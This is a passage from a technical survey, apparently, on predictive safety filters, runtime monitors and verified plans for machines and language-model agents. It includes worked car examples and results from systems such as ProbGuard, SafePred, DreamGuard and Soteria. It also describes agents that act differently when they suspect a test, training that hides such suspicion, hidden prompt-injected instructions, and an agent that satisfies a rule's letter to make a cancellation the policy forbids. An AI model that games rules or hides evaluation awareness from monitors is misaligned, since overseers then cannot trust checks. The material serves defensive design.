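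If a valid plan can begin with the proposal, the smallest distance from the proposal is zero and the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter changes it as little as possible. For example, the car might be at d = 5 with v = 3, with "stopped" as the terminal set and plans of three steps. No valid plan begins with speeding up, but one begins with holding the speed, which takes the car to d = 2. Braking by 2 twice then stops it at d = 1. The filter therefore holds the speed, whereas the check with a fixed fallback would brake at once.

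Only a₀ takes effect. The rest of the plan shows that an escape exists, and the filter plans again at the next step.

Schoellig and colleagues note that the problem is a quadratic program if the dynamics are linear and the constraints are flat-sided. With nonlinear dynamics it is nonconvex, so a solver can get stuck and miss a plan that exists. The filter then refuses an action it could have allowed, but this is safe if the filter still has an older plan to follow.

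### Why there is always another plan

Recursive feasibility means that if the filter finds a plan now, a plan will also exist at the next step. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) prove this property by building the next plan from the current one.

Suppose a₀, …, a_{N−1} is a valid plan with states s₀, …, s_N. The filter carries out a₀ and, if the model is right, the system is now in s₁. Drop a₀ from the plan and add one action at the end, κ(s_N), where κ is the terminal controller, a rule that keeps the system in S_f. The new plan is

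a₁, a₂, …, a_{N−1}, κ(s_N),

and it leads through s₁, …, s_N and then f(s_N, κ(s_N)).

This plan has N actions that the machine can carry out. None of the states s₁ to s_N is a failure, since they all belonged to the old plan or its terminal set. The last state is in S_f because κ always keeps the machine in that set. The new plan therefore meets all five constraints. The solver may find a plan closer to the agent's next proposal, but at least this one is available. By induction, if a plan exists at the start, one exists at every later step, whatever the agent proposes.

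For example, the car speeds up at d = 9, v = 3 with the plan +1, −2, −2, which would stop it at d = 3. One step later, the plan −2, −2, 0 is valid, and its last action keeps the stopped car where it is.

The proof holds only if the model is correct and F stays the same. If a pedestrian steps into the road, the old plan may run through where they now stand. A designer who expects moving obstacles has to account for every position those obstacles might reach in the constraints for each step of the plan.

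### Terminal sets that the system cannot stay in

Suppose a designer uses one-step plans and chooses "speed at most 3" as the terminal set because it sounds cautious. At d = 3, v = 2, the agent proposes speeding up. The filter accepts because the resulting state, d = 0, v = 3, is in the terminal set and is not a failure. At the next step the filter finds no plan, because even the hardest braking leaves the car at speed 1, so it hits the wall. The proof fails at the added action, since no action from d = 0, v = 3 leads back into the terminal set.

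Two-step plans would work for this car, but only because all its doomed states crash at the next step. If the brakes could reduce the speed by at most 1 per step, two-step plans would fail too. At d = 8, v = 4, the filter would accept holding the speed, because braking after that leads to d = 1, v = 3. But holding the speed would bring the car to d = 4, v = 4, where the filter would find no two-step plan and the car would be doomed.

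A terminal set can also be safe without being invariant. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, require only a known controller that avoids failure from every state in the set, even if the system leaves the set. Their pendulum experiment with the nonlinear filter uses a terminal set like this. The pendulum has to be within 30 degrees of hanging straight down and turning at no more than 30 degrees per second, with the motor off. If it is at 30 degrees and still moving outwards, it leaves the set but stays far from the forbidden angles. With such a set, the filter can fail to find a new plan even though the machine is safe. It then has to follow its last plan to the end and hand over to the terminal controller.

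### Longer plans or a larger terminal set

With "stopped" as the terminal set, plans of one step exist from 39 of the car's 65 states, namely those with a speed of 2 or less. Plans of two steps exist from all 62 states that can be kept safe. But the agent's proposal uses up the first step of the plan, so a two-step filter leaves only one step for stopping. It takes three steps to accept every safe proposal:

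| Steps in the plan | States with a plan | Safe proposals accepted, out of 218 | Conservatism | Highest speed an accepted action can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 78 | 64% | 0 |
| 2 | 62 | 170 | 22% | 2 |
| 3 | 62 | 218 | 0% | 4 |

The one-step filter never lets a parked car move, and the two-step filter limits the car's speed to 2. Both are safe, so a designer who tests only for crashes would not notice that the horizon is too short.

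With a larger terminal set, the filter can plan fewer steps ahead. Suppose the set contains all 39 states with a speed of 2 or less. This set is invariant because the car can stop from any of these states without moving further. A one-step filter then accepts 170 of the 218 safe proposals, and a two-step filter accepts all of them. If the terminal set were the whole kernel, one step would be enough, but the designer would have to compute the kernel first.

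Longer plans take more computing time. The car has four actions, so there are 64 sequences of three steps and about a trillion of 20 steps. Solvers for continuous actions also slow down, even though they don't try every sequence. In *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026), the time for a full solve on a robot arm grew from 5.7 to 39 milliseconds as the horizon got longer.

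The filter can also enlarge its terminal set while it runs by adding states from which it has found a plan, since each has a known escape route. In the linear case, if the optimisation problem is convex, any mixture of these states also has a plan, so Wabersich and Zeilinger can add the whole region between them. They tried this on a simulated mass on a spring with ten-step plans. Over 115 steps, the terminal set grew from a small region around the resting point to cover a large part of the permitted states.

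### Planning with a model that is slightly wrong

If the model is wrong, the system does not arrive exactly at s₁, and the shifted plan starts from the wrong place. The system may then touch the failure set or miss the terminal set. The usual remedy, constraint tightening, is to plan with limits that are stricter than the real ones and get stricter at later steps. At the next time step, step i + 1 of the old plan becomes step i of the new one, where the limit is a little looser. That difference leaves room for the prediction error.

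Suppose the road is slippery and the car may travel 1 unit further than predicted whenever it moves. The filter can require every plan to keep 1 unit free for each step in which the car has moved. If the car then slides 1 unit, the remaining plan has one fewer moving step and needs 1 unit less. With this margin, the filter allows speeding up at speed 3 only from a distance of 8 or more, compared with 6 on a dry road.

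For continuous systems, Wabersich and Zeilinger scale the limits at step i of the plan by 1 − ε_i, where

ε_i = ε × (1 − ρ^{i/2}) / (1 − ρ^{1/2}).

Here ε sets the margin for one step, and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how slowly feedback can correct a deviation. The margin has to grow less when correction is faster. In the pendulum experiment, with ρ = 0.99, ε = 0.02 and plans of 20 steps, ε₂₀ is about 0.38, so a plan has to end within about 19 degrees of straight down instead of 30. For any choice of ε, the filter provably tolerates some size of model error. The probability that the system stays safe indefinitely is then at least the probability that the errors always stay within their estimated bounds.

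In the linear version of the filter, the machine carries out the planned action plus a correction proportional to its deviation from the planned path. The designer computes a set Ω that this deviation never leaves, so the real path stays in a tube of fixed width around the plan. The filter then shrinks the set of permitted states by Ω, and also shrinks the set of permitted actions because the correction needs some of the motor's strength. For the mass on a spring, where the model's parameters were 20 per cent off, Wabersich and Zeilinger computed Ω from 600 measurements. It covers every possible disturbance with a probability of 0.97.

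A solver planning with a learned model searches for any plan that satisfies the constraints, so it may find one that looks safe only because the model mispredicts its outcome. In *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026) train several neural networks on the same data and permit only plans on which the networks largely agree. None of 100,000 simulated runs of a cart with a pole left the predicted tube.

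They then used a simplified filter while training agents on a pendulum, the cart and a drone. The agents committed far fewer violations than with an earlier filter that allowed plans in uncertain regions, especially on the cart and the drone. But the simplifications remove the formal guarantee, and solving the problem is still too slow for real hardware.

Practical systems often allow for model error by adding a safety distance. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a delivery robot that drove through ten random obstacle arrangements using ten-step plans. The computed safety value sometimes fell slightly below zero, which should not happen if the model and sensors are exact. The robot still hit nothing, because the planner treated the obstacles as larger than they were.

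### When the solver finds nothing

If the solver runs out of time, gets stuck, or has no plan to find, the filter can continue with the last valid plan, as Black-Box Simplex does. Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter first tries to find a plan of N steps. If this fails, it solves the problem again with N − 1 steps, then N − 2, and so on at each further failure. The rest of the last valid plan always solves the shorter problem. After N failures in a row, the system has reached the terminal set and the terminal controller takes over.

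The linear version carries out the stored actions with the tube's correction instead of solving the shorter problem. This is more robust, because a solver that has just failed may fail again on the shorter problem. It is also much faster. In *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations*, moving to the next action of the stored plan took 0.08 to 0.13 milliseconds, while a full solve took 12 to 35 milliseconds on average.

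The stored plan helps only if the system is still close to it. An unexpected push can move the machine to a state from which no plan stays within the limits, and the filter then cannot choose an action. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore let plans violate the limits when necessary. The filter first finds the smallest total violation that any plan needs. Then, among the plans that violate the limits no more than that, it picks the one whose first action is closest to the proposed action. If a plan without violations exists, the smallest violation is zero and the filter works as before.

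Relaxing the limits alone may not bring the system back, because each new plan could repeat the old one's violation and the total would never shrink. The 2021 version adds the same kind of tightening as before, so that a violation is penalized less each time the plan moves forward by a step. It also replaces the plain terminal set with a barrier function that can be made to decrease outside the set. With both changes, the violations tend to zero if nothing else disturbs the system and it did not start too far out.

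Wabersich and Zeilinger simulated a car that drove at about 5 metres per second and had to stay within 2 metres of the centre line. They started the car outside the safe set, at the most extreme states their theory covers, and it returned to the set every time. Each plan had 50 steps spanning 2.5 seconds.

Soft limits make sense if the system can survive a violation, such as drifting out of a lane or briefly exceeding a temperature limit. For the car at d = 1, v = 4, the softened filter would apply the hardest braking, and the car would hit the wall at speed 2 instead of 4.

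### Solve times and interventions

*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) makes bounded execution time the first requirement for a safety filter and describes the online computation of predictive filters as substantial. A filter has to finish within the control period every time, so a low average solve time is only weak evidence that it meets this requirement.

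In the pendulum experiment, the computer had 50 milliseconds for each step. The task was to swing the pendulum up without going more than 5 degrees past the top. The learning algorithm could only apply full torque one way and then the other. With the filter, it succeeded after eight attempts without a violation, but it broke the limits when the filter was removed. The filter intervened less often as the model improved, so some of the early interventions were due to uncertainty about the pendulum rather than real danger.

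Roullier, Chevet and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader*, ran a predictive filter on a 23.2-tonne loader under production conditions. Their terminal set contains the states from which the loader can stop before it reaches any obstacle. A neural network predicts the loader's behavior well but is too slow for planning, so they trained a second network to follow speed commands and planned with a simple formula for how the loader and this second network behave together. The solver has 250 milliseconds at each step and starts from the previous plan. The filter uses the current obstacles at each step, so nobody has to recompute a safe set when they change.

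A filter that measures only the distance between its first action and the agent's proposed action can leave a machine off its route after an intervention. Roullier and colleagues therefore predict the path the agent's policy would have taken and penalise deviations from it over the whole plan. In simulation, the loader avoided every obstacle and stayed closer to its route than with earlier filters. The prediction affects only which valid plan the filter chooses, so if it is wrong, the loader drives less well but the constraints still hold.

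A neural network can also take over part of the solver's work. In *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations*, a network generates a whole plan, and the filter either accepts it or continues with the stored one. Each decision takes 0.32 to 0.46 milliseconds. Without the filter, the networks violated constraints in 0.6 to 7.0 per cent of episodes, and with it there were no violations in the tests without disturbances.

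At first the filter rejected most suggestions, many of them for reasons unrelated to safety, because it also required each new plan to improve the task objective by a certain amount. When the researchers loosened this requirement, the share of suggestions the filter used rose from 35.7 to 98.3 per cent on a vehicle and from 4.4 to 97.1 per cent on a robot arm. A designer who measures how conservative a filter is should therefore record which constraint caused each refusal.

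### An agent that does not cooperate

The filter's guarantee assumes nothing about the agent except that the filter can override it, so the guarantee holds even if the agent is trying to cause a failure.

Two experiments with human drivers show how much a filter's behaviour can depend on the agent. Both filters used learned safe sets and need the same power to override the agent. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), a driver tried to race around an oval track. The filter mostly left the steering alone on the straights and slowed the car before the turns, with computing times of about 3 milliseconds. In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026), a professional driver was told to leave a marked corridor. The filter changed the driver's command 84.1 per cent of the time while the car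 was moving. When it intervened near the edge of the safe set, it steered in the same direction as the driver in only 12 to 37 per cent of cases. An intervention rate measured with a cooperative agent is therefore little help in predicting the rate with a hostile one.

The optimisation problem needs some changes for software agents because there is no obvious distance between actions such as deleting a file and sending an email. A filter that cannot find a plan for the proposed action will usually have to refuse it and ask again. The filter can still search for a plan. In the shopping example with the $50 budget, a plan is a list of items to remove, and the terminal set contains the carts within budget. If the filter plans only two removals ahead, it will find no plan for a cart that needs three, even when the agent has five removals left.

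### When the override comes late

At d = 5, v = 3, the filter replaces speeding up with holding the speed. If this override arrives one step late, the car carries out the agent's command first, reaches d = 1, v = 4, and can no longer avoid a crash. The override was correct, but the proof assumes that the machine carries out the filter's action at the same step.

Such delays are common on real hardware. *FastBridge* (2026) reports the timing of a filter based on a backup barrier function during four quadrotor flights. Each pass of the control loop took 34.3 milliseconds on average, and 7 of 4,092 passes overran their deadline. The median command was about 82 milliseconds old, and the oldest was 153 milliseconds. Even at 1 metre per second, a quadrotor flies 15 centimetres in 153 milliseconds, and in these flights it came as close as 17 centimetres to an obstacle.

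A delay is harmless if the model includes it. The loader follows a new speed command with a delay of about 1.3 seconds, and the planning formula of Roullier and colleagues includes this delay, so the planned braking starts early enough. The filter can handle computing time in the same way. While the current action is still running, the filter predicts the state the machine will be in when that action ends and plans from there, so the next action is ready by the time the machine reaches that state. The agent then has to propose each action one step earlier, and the margin for model error has to cover one more step of prediction.

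The designer also has to decide what the machine does if the filter misses its deadline. If the agent's command goes through by default, it runs unchecked whenever the solver is too slow, which is most likely in crowded situations where plans are hard to find. The default should be the next action of the stored plan, which needs no computation.

If the agent's commands reach the machine directly and the filter can only intervene one step later, a single valid plan is no longer enough. The filter has to account for anything the agent might do in the meantime, as SOTER does with its window of two periods.

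## Using the agent's own predicted or declared next steps

A check can predict what this particular agent will do next and approve the action if that course avoids failure. A planning filter, by contrast, approves an action because an escape exists, even if the agent would never take it. The assumption that the agent will act as predicted is the least cautious one, because a wrong prediction can lead the check to approve an action that ends in failure.

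Predictions are rarely certain, so practical systems work with probabilities. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) defines a predictive monitor as a program that takes the history so far and returns the probability that a bad pattern appears now or within the next k steps.

### What a good driver gains

Suppose the car's fallback brakes by 1. A check based on this fallback rejects 22 of the 218 safe proposals. If the agent always brakes by 2 in time, a check that predicts this correctly accepts all 218. For example, speeding up at d = 9, v = 3 leads to d = 5, v = 4. Braking by 1 from there would fail, but this agent would brake by 2 and stop at d = 3.

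Only these 218 proposals are safe, so prediction helps only when the agent is better than the fallback or when nobody can compute the viability kernel.

Now suppose the owner installs a new agent that holds its speed at d = 5, v = 4. The check refuses the action and hands over to the gentle fallback, but too late to prevent a crash. The check could have prevented it by storing the predicted braking and carrying it out itself. But then it would be relying on its own control of the brakes, and how the agent usually behaves would no longer matter.

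### From logs to a Markov chain

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, learn an agent's habits from logs. Like Baheri and Wei, they describe each state by a few yes-or-no predicates, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. ProbGuard then counts how often one state follows another and builds a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. With n_ij observed moves from state i to state j, n_i moves out of i in total, and k_i possible next states, the estimate is

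P(j, given i) = (n_ij + 1) / (n_i + k_i).

The added 1 gives possible but unseen moves a small probability. Suppose the logs contain 30 visits to d = 5, v = 4, and the agent braked by 2 every time. Three next states are possible, so the chain gives that move a probability of 31/33, or 94 per cent. The doomed state d = 1, v = 4 gets 1/33, or 3 per cent, although the agent never went there.

While the agent runs, ProbGuard looks up the probability that the chain never reaches an unsafe state from the current state. It raises an alarm if this probability is below a threshold θ, so a higher θ is stricter. The chain contains no actions, so at d = 5, v = 4, the probability is the same whether the agent is about to brake or hold its speed. It drops to zero only at d = 1, v = 4, when the car can no longer avoid an unsafe state. To check a proposed action, a designer can compute the next state with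 a world model and look up the probability there.

Wang and colleagues first tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. ProbGuard warned before the violation in all seven scenarios. At θ = 0.3 it raised no false alarms on safe runs, but three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. The false-alarm rate rose to 75 per cent at θ = 0.5 and 100 per cent at θ = 0.7, the setting needed for the longest warning, 38.66 seconds.

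In the second test, GPT-4o-mini controlled a simulated household robot. ProbGuard could respond to a warning by stopping the task or by adding the warning to the agent's prompt:

| Response | Threshold θ | Unsafe | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | none | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
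| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Each chain came from only 30 logged runs. To certify with 95 per cent confidence that an estimate is within 0.1 of the truth, Wang and colleagues would have needed between 185 and 1,016 runs for driving and between 530 and 100,000 for the household tasks. The driving figures assume that moves absent from the logs have zero probability, because the version with the added 1 would need an impractical amount of data. More runs cannot make up for a missing predicate, which is also true of Baheri and Wei's certificate.

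### Forecasts from learned world models

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to forecast the effects of an action on a computer. In the paper's example, an agent gets a project running by changing the system's Python version, but this breaks other programs that need the old version.

SafePred's language model receives the current screen, the proposed action, the task, the safety policies, the agent's plan and up to seven recent steps. It predicts the next screen and, separately, how the action will affect the rest of the task, for example by creating a permanent obstacle. It then lists the policies that the action would violate. If the resulting risk score is too high, the agent gets an explanation and revises its action and plan. SafePred doesn't simulate the later steps one by one, because Chen, Liao and colleagues consider such simulations unreliable when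 screens change or attackers interfere.

SafePred increased a GPT-4o agent's compliance with the policies on two benchmarks. On OS-Harm, which covers harmful behaviour on a desktop computer, the share of tasks that complied rose from 87.0 to 99.0 per cent. On WASP, which covers web pages with hidden malicious instructions, it rose from 54.8 to 97.6 per cent. The agent also completed more tasks, because it received advice as well as refusals.

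The forecast seems to help less than these figures suggest. When the guardrails only had to label individual steps on WASP as safe or unsafe, SafePred was right 90.6 per cent of the time and flagged 4.5 per cent of the safe steps. Among the guardrails without forecasts, the most accurate was right 89.5 per cent of the time, and another flagged only 2.5 per cent of the safe steps.

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written forecast with a small recurrent network that summarises the history in a fixed-size state. For each proposed action, the network predicts the next state and computes two scores, one for immediate harm and one for growing risk. The second score is meant for sequences such as finding an internal file, moving it to a shared folder and then creating a public link. Its training target is highest just before the harmful step and decreases for earlier steps.

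A high immediate score blocks the action, and a high combined score puts it on hold. Lin and colleagues set the thresholds using safe runs. They take the highest score in each run and sort these values from lowest to highest. With 99 runs and a target false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, they use the 95th value as the threshold. The target should hold for new safe runs of the same kind.

They trained and calibrated DreamGuard on SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk builds up over several steps. They then applied the same thresholds to three benchmarks of attacks on agents, and ran SafePred on all four:

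| Benchmark | DreamGuard: unsafe runs detected | DreamGuard: false alarms | SafePred: unsafe runs detected | SafePred: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 37.0% | 44.4% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 33.5% | 5.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 37.5% | 1.2% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 14.7% | 30.8% |

DreamGuard took about 25 milliseconds per call, while SafePred took 7 to 20 seconds. SafePred was built for agents that operate a screen, so these benchmarks may not suit it. DreamGuard's false-alarm rate was eight times as high on AgentDojo as on the benchmark used to set its thresholds.

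SafePred relies on a language model's predictions of what will happen, and DreamGuard relies on what followed similar steps in its training data. Neither system models the particular agent it checks, so both assume a typical agent, which may be more or less careful than the one in use.

### When the agent stops matching the prediction

A prediction that is correct for one agent can be wrong for its successor. For example, Baheri and Wei's certificate for a single scripted agent gave no protection against an adversarial one. An attack can make a prediction wrong just as an update can, because a hidden instruction can make a well-behaved agent act in ways that don't appear in any log.

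Even an agent that stays the same can be unpredictable in a new situation. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of an AI that chooses between two treatments. It has learned their effects correctly, and observers have seen all of its behaviour. Then it meets patients whose blood pressure another drug holds fixed. Two internal models fit everything the observers have seen, but the AI would favour the first treatment under one model and the second under the other. Observers can infer only that its preference for the second treatment lies between −0.4 and 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1.

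In other cases, observers can rule out some of the agent's choices. This is more often possible if the new condition was common in the data. But the result assumes that the agent chooses the best action according to its own model, and language-model agents often make mistakes.

The agent may also behave differently because something is checking it. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for language models that control robots, looked for signs in the models' reasoning that they suspected a test. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 24 per cent of the episodes with such signs were unsafe, compared with 39 per cent of the others. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, since one model suspected a simulated test and carried out the hazardous instruction anyway. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises experiments that directly changed models' awareness of tests.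 The effects on safety varied in size and direction.

Searching the agent's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test may not help. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can amplify behaviour that depends on oversight. In one monitored sales task, the model raised the possibility of a test in 25 per cent of episodes before training and in none afterwards.

Predicting an agent's next steps in a hard task may require a model that could do the task itself. A check could run a copy of the agent in a simulator, but this brings back the problem of putting the whole controller into the world model. The simulator must also predict what other actors will do. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) found that language models' errors accumulate over several steps, especially when the models don't know the other actors' future actions.

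The objection is weaker if the check only needs to predict one feature of the agent's behaviour. To approve a fast approach, the check only has to predict whether the car will brake in time. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) used a simple statistical model to predict decisions by highly capable language models and explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variation. Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, trained forecasters that read a model's reasoning once and estimate, for instance, how likely the model is to repeat its answer. These results show that a smaller predictor can be useful, but not that it can find the one run in a thousand in which a normally careful agent fails to brake.

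### When the verdict changes the behaviour

The verdict depends on what the agent will do next, but it also affects what the agent does next. Suppose an agent holds its speed and crashes if approved at d = 9, v = 3, but brakes hard on all later approaches if refused. A check trained on the runs after refusals predicts braking and approves, so the agent crashes. Once retrained on the runs after approvals, the check predicts a crash and refuses, which makes the agent careful again. If the owner keeps retraining the check on the latest runs, its verdict may switch back and forth forever.

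*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) avoids this circle by treating the released output as an intervention. For a safety check, this means predicting what would happen *if the check approved the action*. In the example, the prediction is a crash, so the check refuses, and the agent's good behaviour after refusals is no reason to change the verdict. Later verdicts also affect the agent, but if the number of steps is fixed, the check can work backwards from the last step.

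This solves the logical problem, but the check still needs data on how the agent responds to approvals and refusals. Logs of an agent that ran without checks contain no such data. ProbGuard collects its logs before deployment and does not update them while it runs.

Forecasting becomes circular again if the agent can read the forecast, as when ProbGuard adds a warning to the prompt. An agent might brake if the forecast predicts braking and fail to brake if it predicts a crash, so either forecast would come true. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues let separate, auditable code choose between such forecasts, and it may choose the safer one. If no forecast would remain true once released, the code picks one that comes close. In that case, a safety check can also refuse the action if it has a safe replacement.

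### Retraining, margins and warnings

The usual response to changing behaviour is to collect new data and retrain. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of predictions that affect what they predict, describes a cycle in which people optimise a model, its deployment changes the data, and they optimise it again. Each new model is trained on behaviour under the old one, so the first runs after each update carry the most risk.

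A safety margin can cover this gap. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, study a car whose plan affects how a pedestrian walks. The car keeps clear of a zone around the pedestrian's predicted path. After each round, they measure how wide the zone had to be under the current plan, then add a margin for the next one:

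next radius = measured radius + β × change in the plan.

β is the limit on how strongly the pedestrian can react. If the measured radius is 1.2 metres and the planned change could shift the pedestrian's path by at most 0.3 metres, the next radius is 1.5 metres. The guarantee is probabilistic and requires a safe radius for the first round.

When applied to checking an AI agent, the method treats the agent as the pedestrian and the approval rule as the car's plan. It needs a limit, β, on how much the agent's behaviour changes when the rule changes. A language-model agent may respond to a single refusal by switching to a completely different tool, so nobody can give a trustworthy β for it.

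A prediction is safest when used only as a warning. If trouble is predicted, the check can refuse the action or ask the agent to reconsider, but approval still requires a test that doesn't depend on the agent's habits, such as whether a working fallback exists. A wrong prediction can then slow the agent's progress but can't get a dangerous action approved. The designer also gives up the extra approvals that made prediction attractive. With the gentle fallback, the check would again refuse the 22 fast approaches.

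### Declaring the plan first

The agent can also declare its next steps, so the checker doesn't have to predict them. The checker verifies the plan before the first action, then allows only actions that follow it. This works even if the agent's declaration is dishonest, as long as the checker can block every departure from the plan.

In *Soteria*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) built such a system for language-model agents that use tools. People first turn the written policies into formal rules, with help from a language model. Each tool also gets a contract stating what must be true before a call and what will be true of the result.

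For each task, the agent writes a plan as a guarded transition system, which is a diagram of stages connected by tool calls, with conditions that decide which branch to follow. A plan for cancelling a flight might look up the reservation and calculate the time since booking. If 24 hours or less have passed, it cancels the flight, and otherwise it ends without cancelling.

A program verifier called Dafny then tries to prove three things:

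- Every tool call in the plan meets that tool's requirements.
- The plan never reaches a stage where no branch applies.
- Every path through the plan obeys all the rules.

The plan above fails the third test because the airline's policy requires the agent to confirm first that no part of the trip has been flown. Before the agent calls any tool, the verifier reports the missing step and the agent gets up to eight attempts to repair the plan. Plans can reuse verified sub-plans for common procedures but cannot contain loops.

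The proof covers every result that the tool contracts allow. In the terms used for the car, it tests one continuation against every next state in the model. Unlike a fixed fallback, this continuation is meant to finish the job, and the agent writes a new one for each task.

### After a blocked action

Soteria can enforce a plan in two ways. In strict mode, the agent may make only the calls that the plan allows at the current stage. In guided mode, which He and colleagues describe as standard, the agent gets the remaining steps as a worklist but may do other things. A monitor adds each proposed call to the history and blocks the call if the resulting history would break a rule. If the agent tries to cancel without the flown-status check, it is told which rule it broke, and the missing step appears on its worklist.

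Suppose the user also wants to look up a second reservation. Guided mode allows this harmless call, while strict mode refuses it because it isn't in the plan. But once the agent leaves the plan in guided mode, there is no longer a proof that it can finish its remaining duties, although the monitor can still block forbidden calls. One rule, for example, requires the agent to read a file back after writing it, and the monitor can only detect at the end that the agent never did so.

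### What Soteria achieved

He and colleagues tested guided mode with four language models on 207 tasks: 50 airline requests, 114 retail requests and 43 longer jobs with files and other tools. No run with Soteria broke a formal rule. With Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88.0 per cent of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56.0 per cent with the best alternative. The corresponding figures were 90.4 and 46.5 per cent for retail, and 18.6 and 11.6 per cent for the longer jobs.

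They also added the components one at a time on the airline tasks. Success here means that the agent completed the task without a violation:

| Components | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| With verification | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| With sub-plans | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
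| With the monitor | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Verifying the plan made little difference when the agent could ignore it. Most of the improvement came from the monitor, which checks one call at a time.

The count of zero violations is also less surprising than it looks, because the monitor enforces the same rules that define a violation. He et al. corrected some of these rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. In one run without Soteria, an agent upgraded a passenger to business class because business tickets can be cancelled, and then cancelled the trip. The policy does not permit this, but the formal cancellation rule only requires an earlier lookup that shows business class. An agent could satisfy that rule by looking up the reservation again after the upgrade.

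The gain in completed tasks depends on how much planning the owner pays for. With GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning attempts, Soteria averaged 50.8 per cent success over five airline runs, compared with 48.0 per cent for AgentSpec, a rule monitor without plans, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Soteria makes a new plan after each message from the user, so with eight attempts it cost 12.5 cents per airline task with this model, compared with 3.1 cents for the unguarded agent. On the longer jobs, which need only one plan, Soteria was cheaper than the unguarded agent with all four models.

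### When the world departs from the plan

A verified plan has a branch for every result that the contracts allow. If a booking turns out to be 26 hours old, the agent follows the branch for late requests. Soteria handles other surprises, such as a call that fails because of a network timeout, by giving the agent the error and having it try again from the same stage. For payments, this risks charging twice unless the request carries an idempotency key.

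If a call succeeds but its result contradicts the contract, Soteria stops the task. For example, a cancellation tool might report success for a reservation that is still active. The proof relied on the contract, so it is no longer reliable for the remaining steps. Stopping makes sense only if the task can be left half-finished for a while.

In the car example, the agent at d = 9, v = 3 declares that it will speed up and then brake by 2 twice, which should stop the car at d = 3. The first braking step reduces the speed by only 1, so the car is at d = 2 with speed 3 instead of d = 3 with speed 2. A check that compares the result with the plan detects the fault immediately. If the check then stops sending commands and the car holds its speed, the car hits the wall at the next step. If the check instead brakes by 2 and the brakes work, the car slows to speed 1 at d = 1 and can stop there one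 step later.

If the designer had included the brake fault in the contract, the verifier would have rejected the plan at d = 9, because repeated faults would leave no way to stop. Some changes never appear in a tool's result. A flight may depart between the flown-status check and the cancellation, and the history will still contain a valid check. For facts that can change this quickly, the rule has to limit the age of the check, or the tool has to check and cancel in one operation.

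## Sharing a risk limit among later actions

If an agent cannot finish its task with harmless actions alone, a designer can limit the probability of harm over the whole task, for example to 5 per cent. Because the check approves one action at a time, it needs a rule for how much of that limit to reserve for actions the agent has not yet proposed.

### How small risks add up

Suppose each action has a risk c of causing harm, given that nothing has gone wrong before it. The probability of harm somewhere in T actions is then

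1 − (1 − c)^T.

Bengio and colleagues give the example of a 10 per cent risk of harm at each of 25 steps. The agent avoids harm at every step with probability 0.9²⁵, or about 7 per cent, so the probability of harm is about 93 per cent. To keep the total at 5 per cent, each step could carry a risk of only about 0.2 per cent.

Model errors add up in the same way, because Dalrymple and colleagues' bound for n steps, (1 − ε)ⁿ, has the same form. If the probability of a model error, ε, is one in a thousand per step, model errors alone create a risk of up to 2.5 per cent over 25 steps. A designer who wants to limit the actual risk of harm to 5 per cent can then allow a risk of only about 2.5 per cent within the model.

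### Three ways to divide 5 per cent

The simplest rule gives each of the 25 actions an equal share of 0.2 per cent. The total risk cannot exceed the sum of the shares, so it stays within 5 per cent. But the check refuses a single action with a 1 per cent risk, even if the other 24 are harmless. The designer also must know the number of actions in advance, because a task that runs to 50 actions could reach a total of nearly 10 per cent.

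A ledger starts with 5 per cent and subtracts the risk of each approved action. After the 1 per cent action is approved, 4 per cent remains for the other 24. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) applies this idea to language-model agents. If a step would exceed the remaining budget, the system prompts the agent for a different action. If the step would use exactly what remains, the system allows it and then stops the workflow.

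A value-based rule calculates the smallest risk the agent could still achieve from each state an action could lead to. It approves the action if the average of these risks, weighted by how likely each state is, does not exceed the current allowance.

The table compares the three rules, with equal shares and the ledger counting only harm at the next step:

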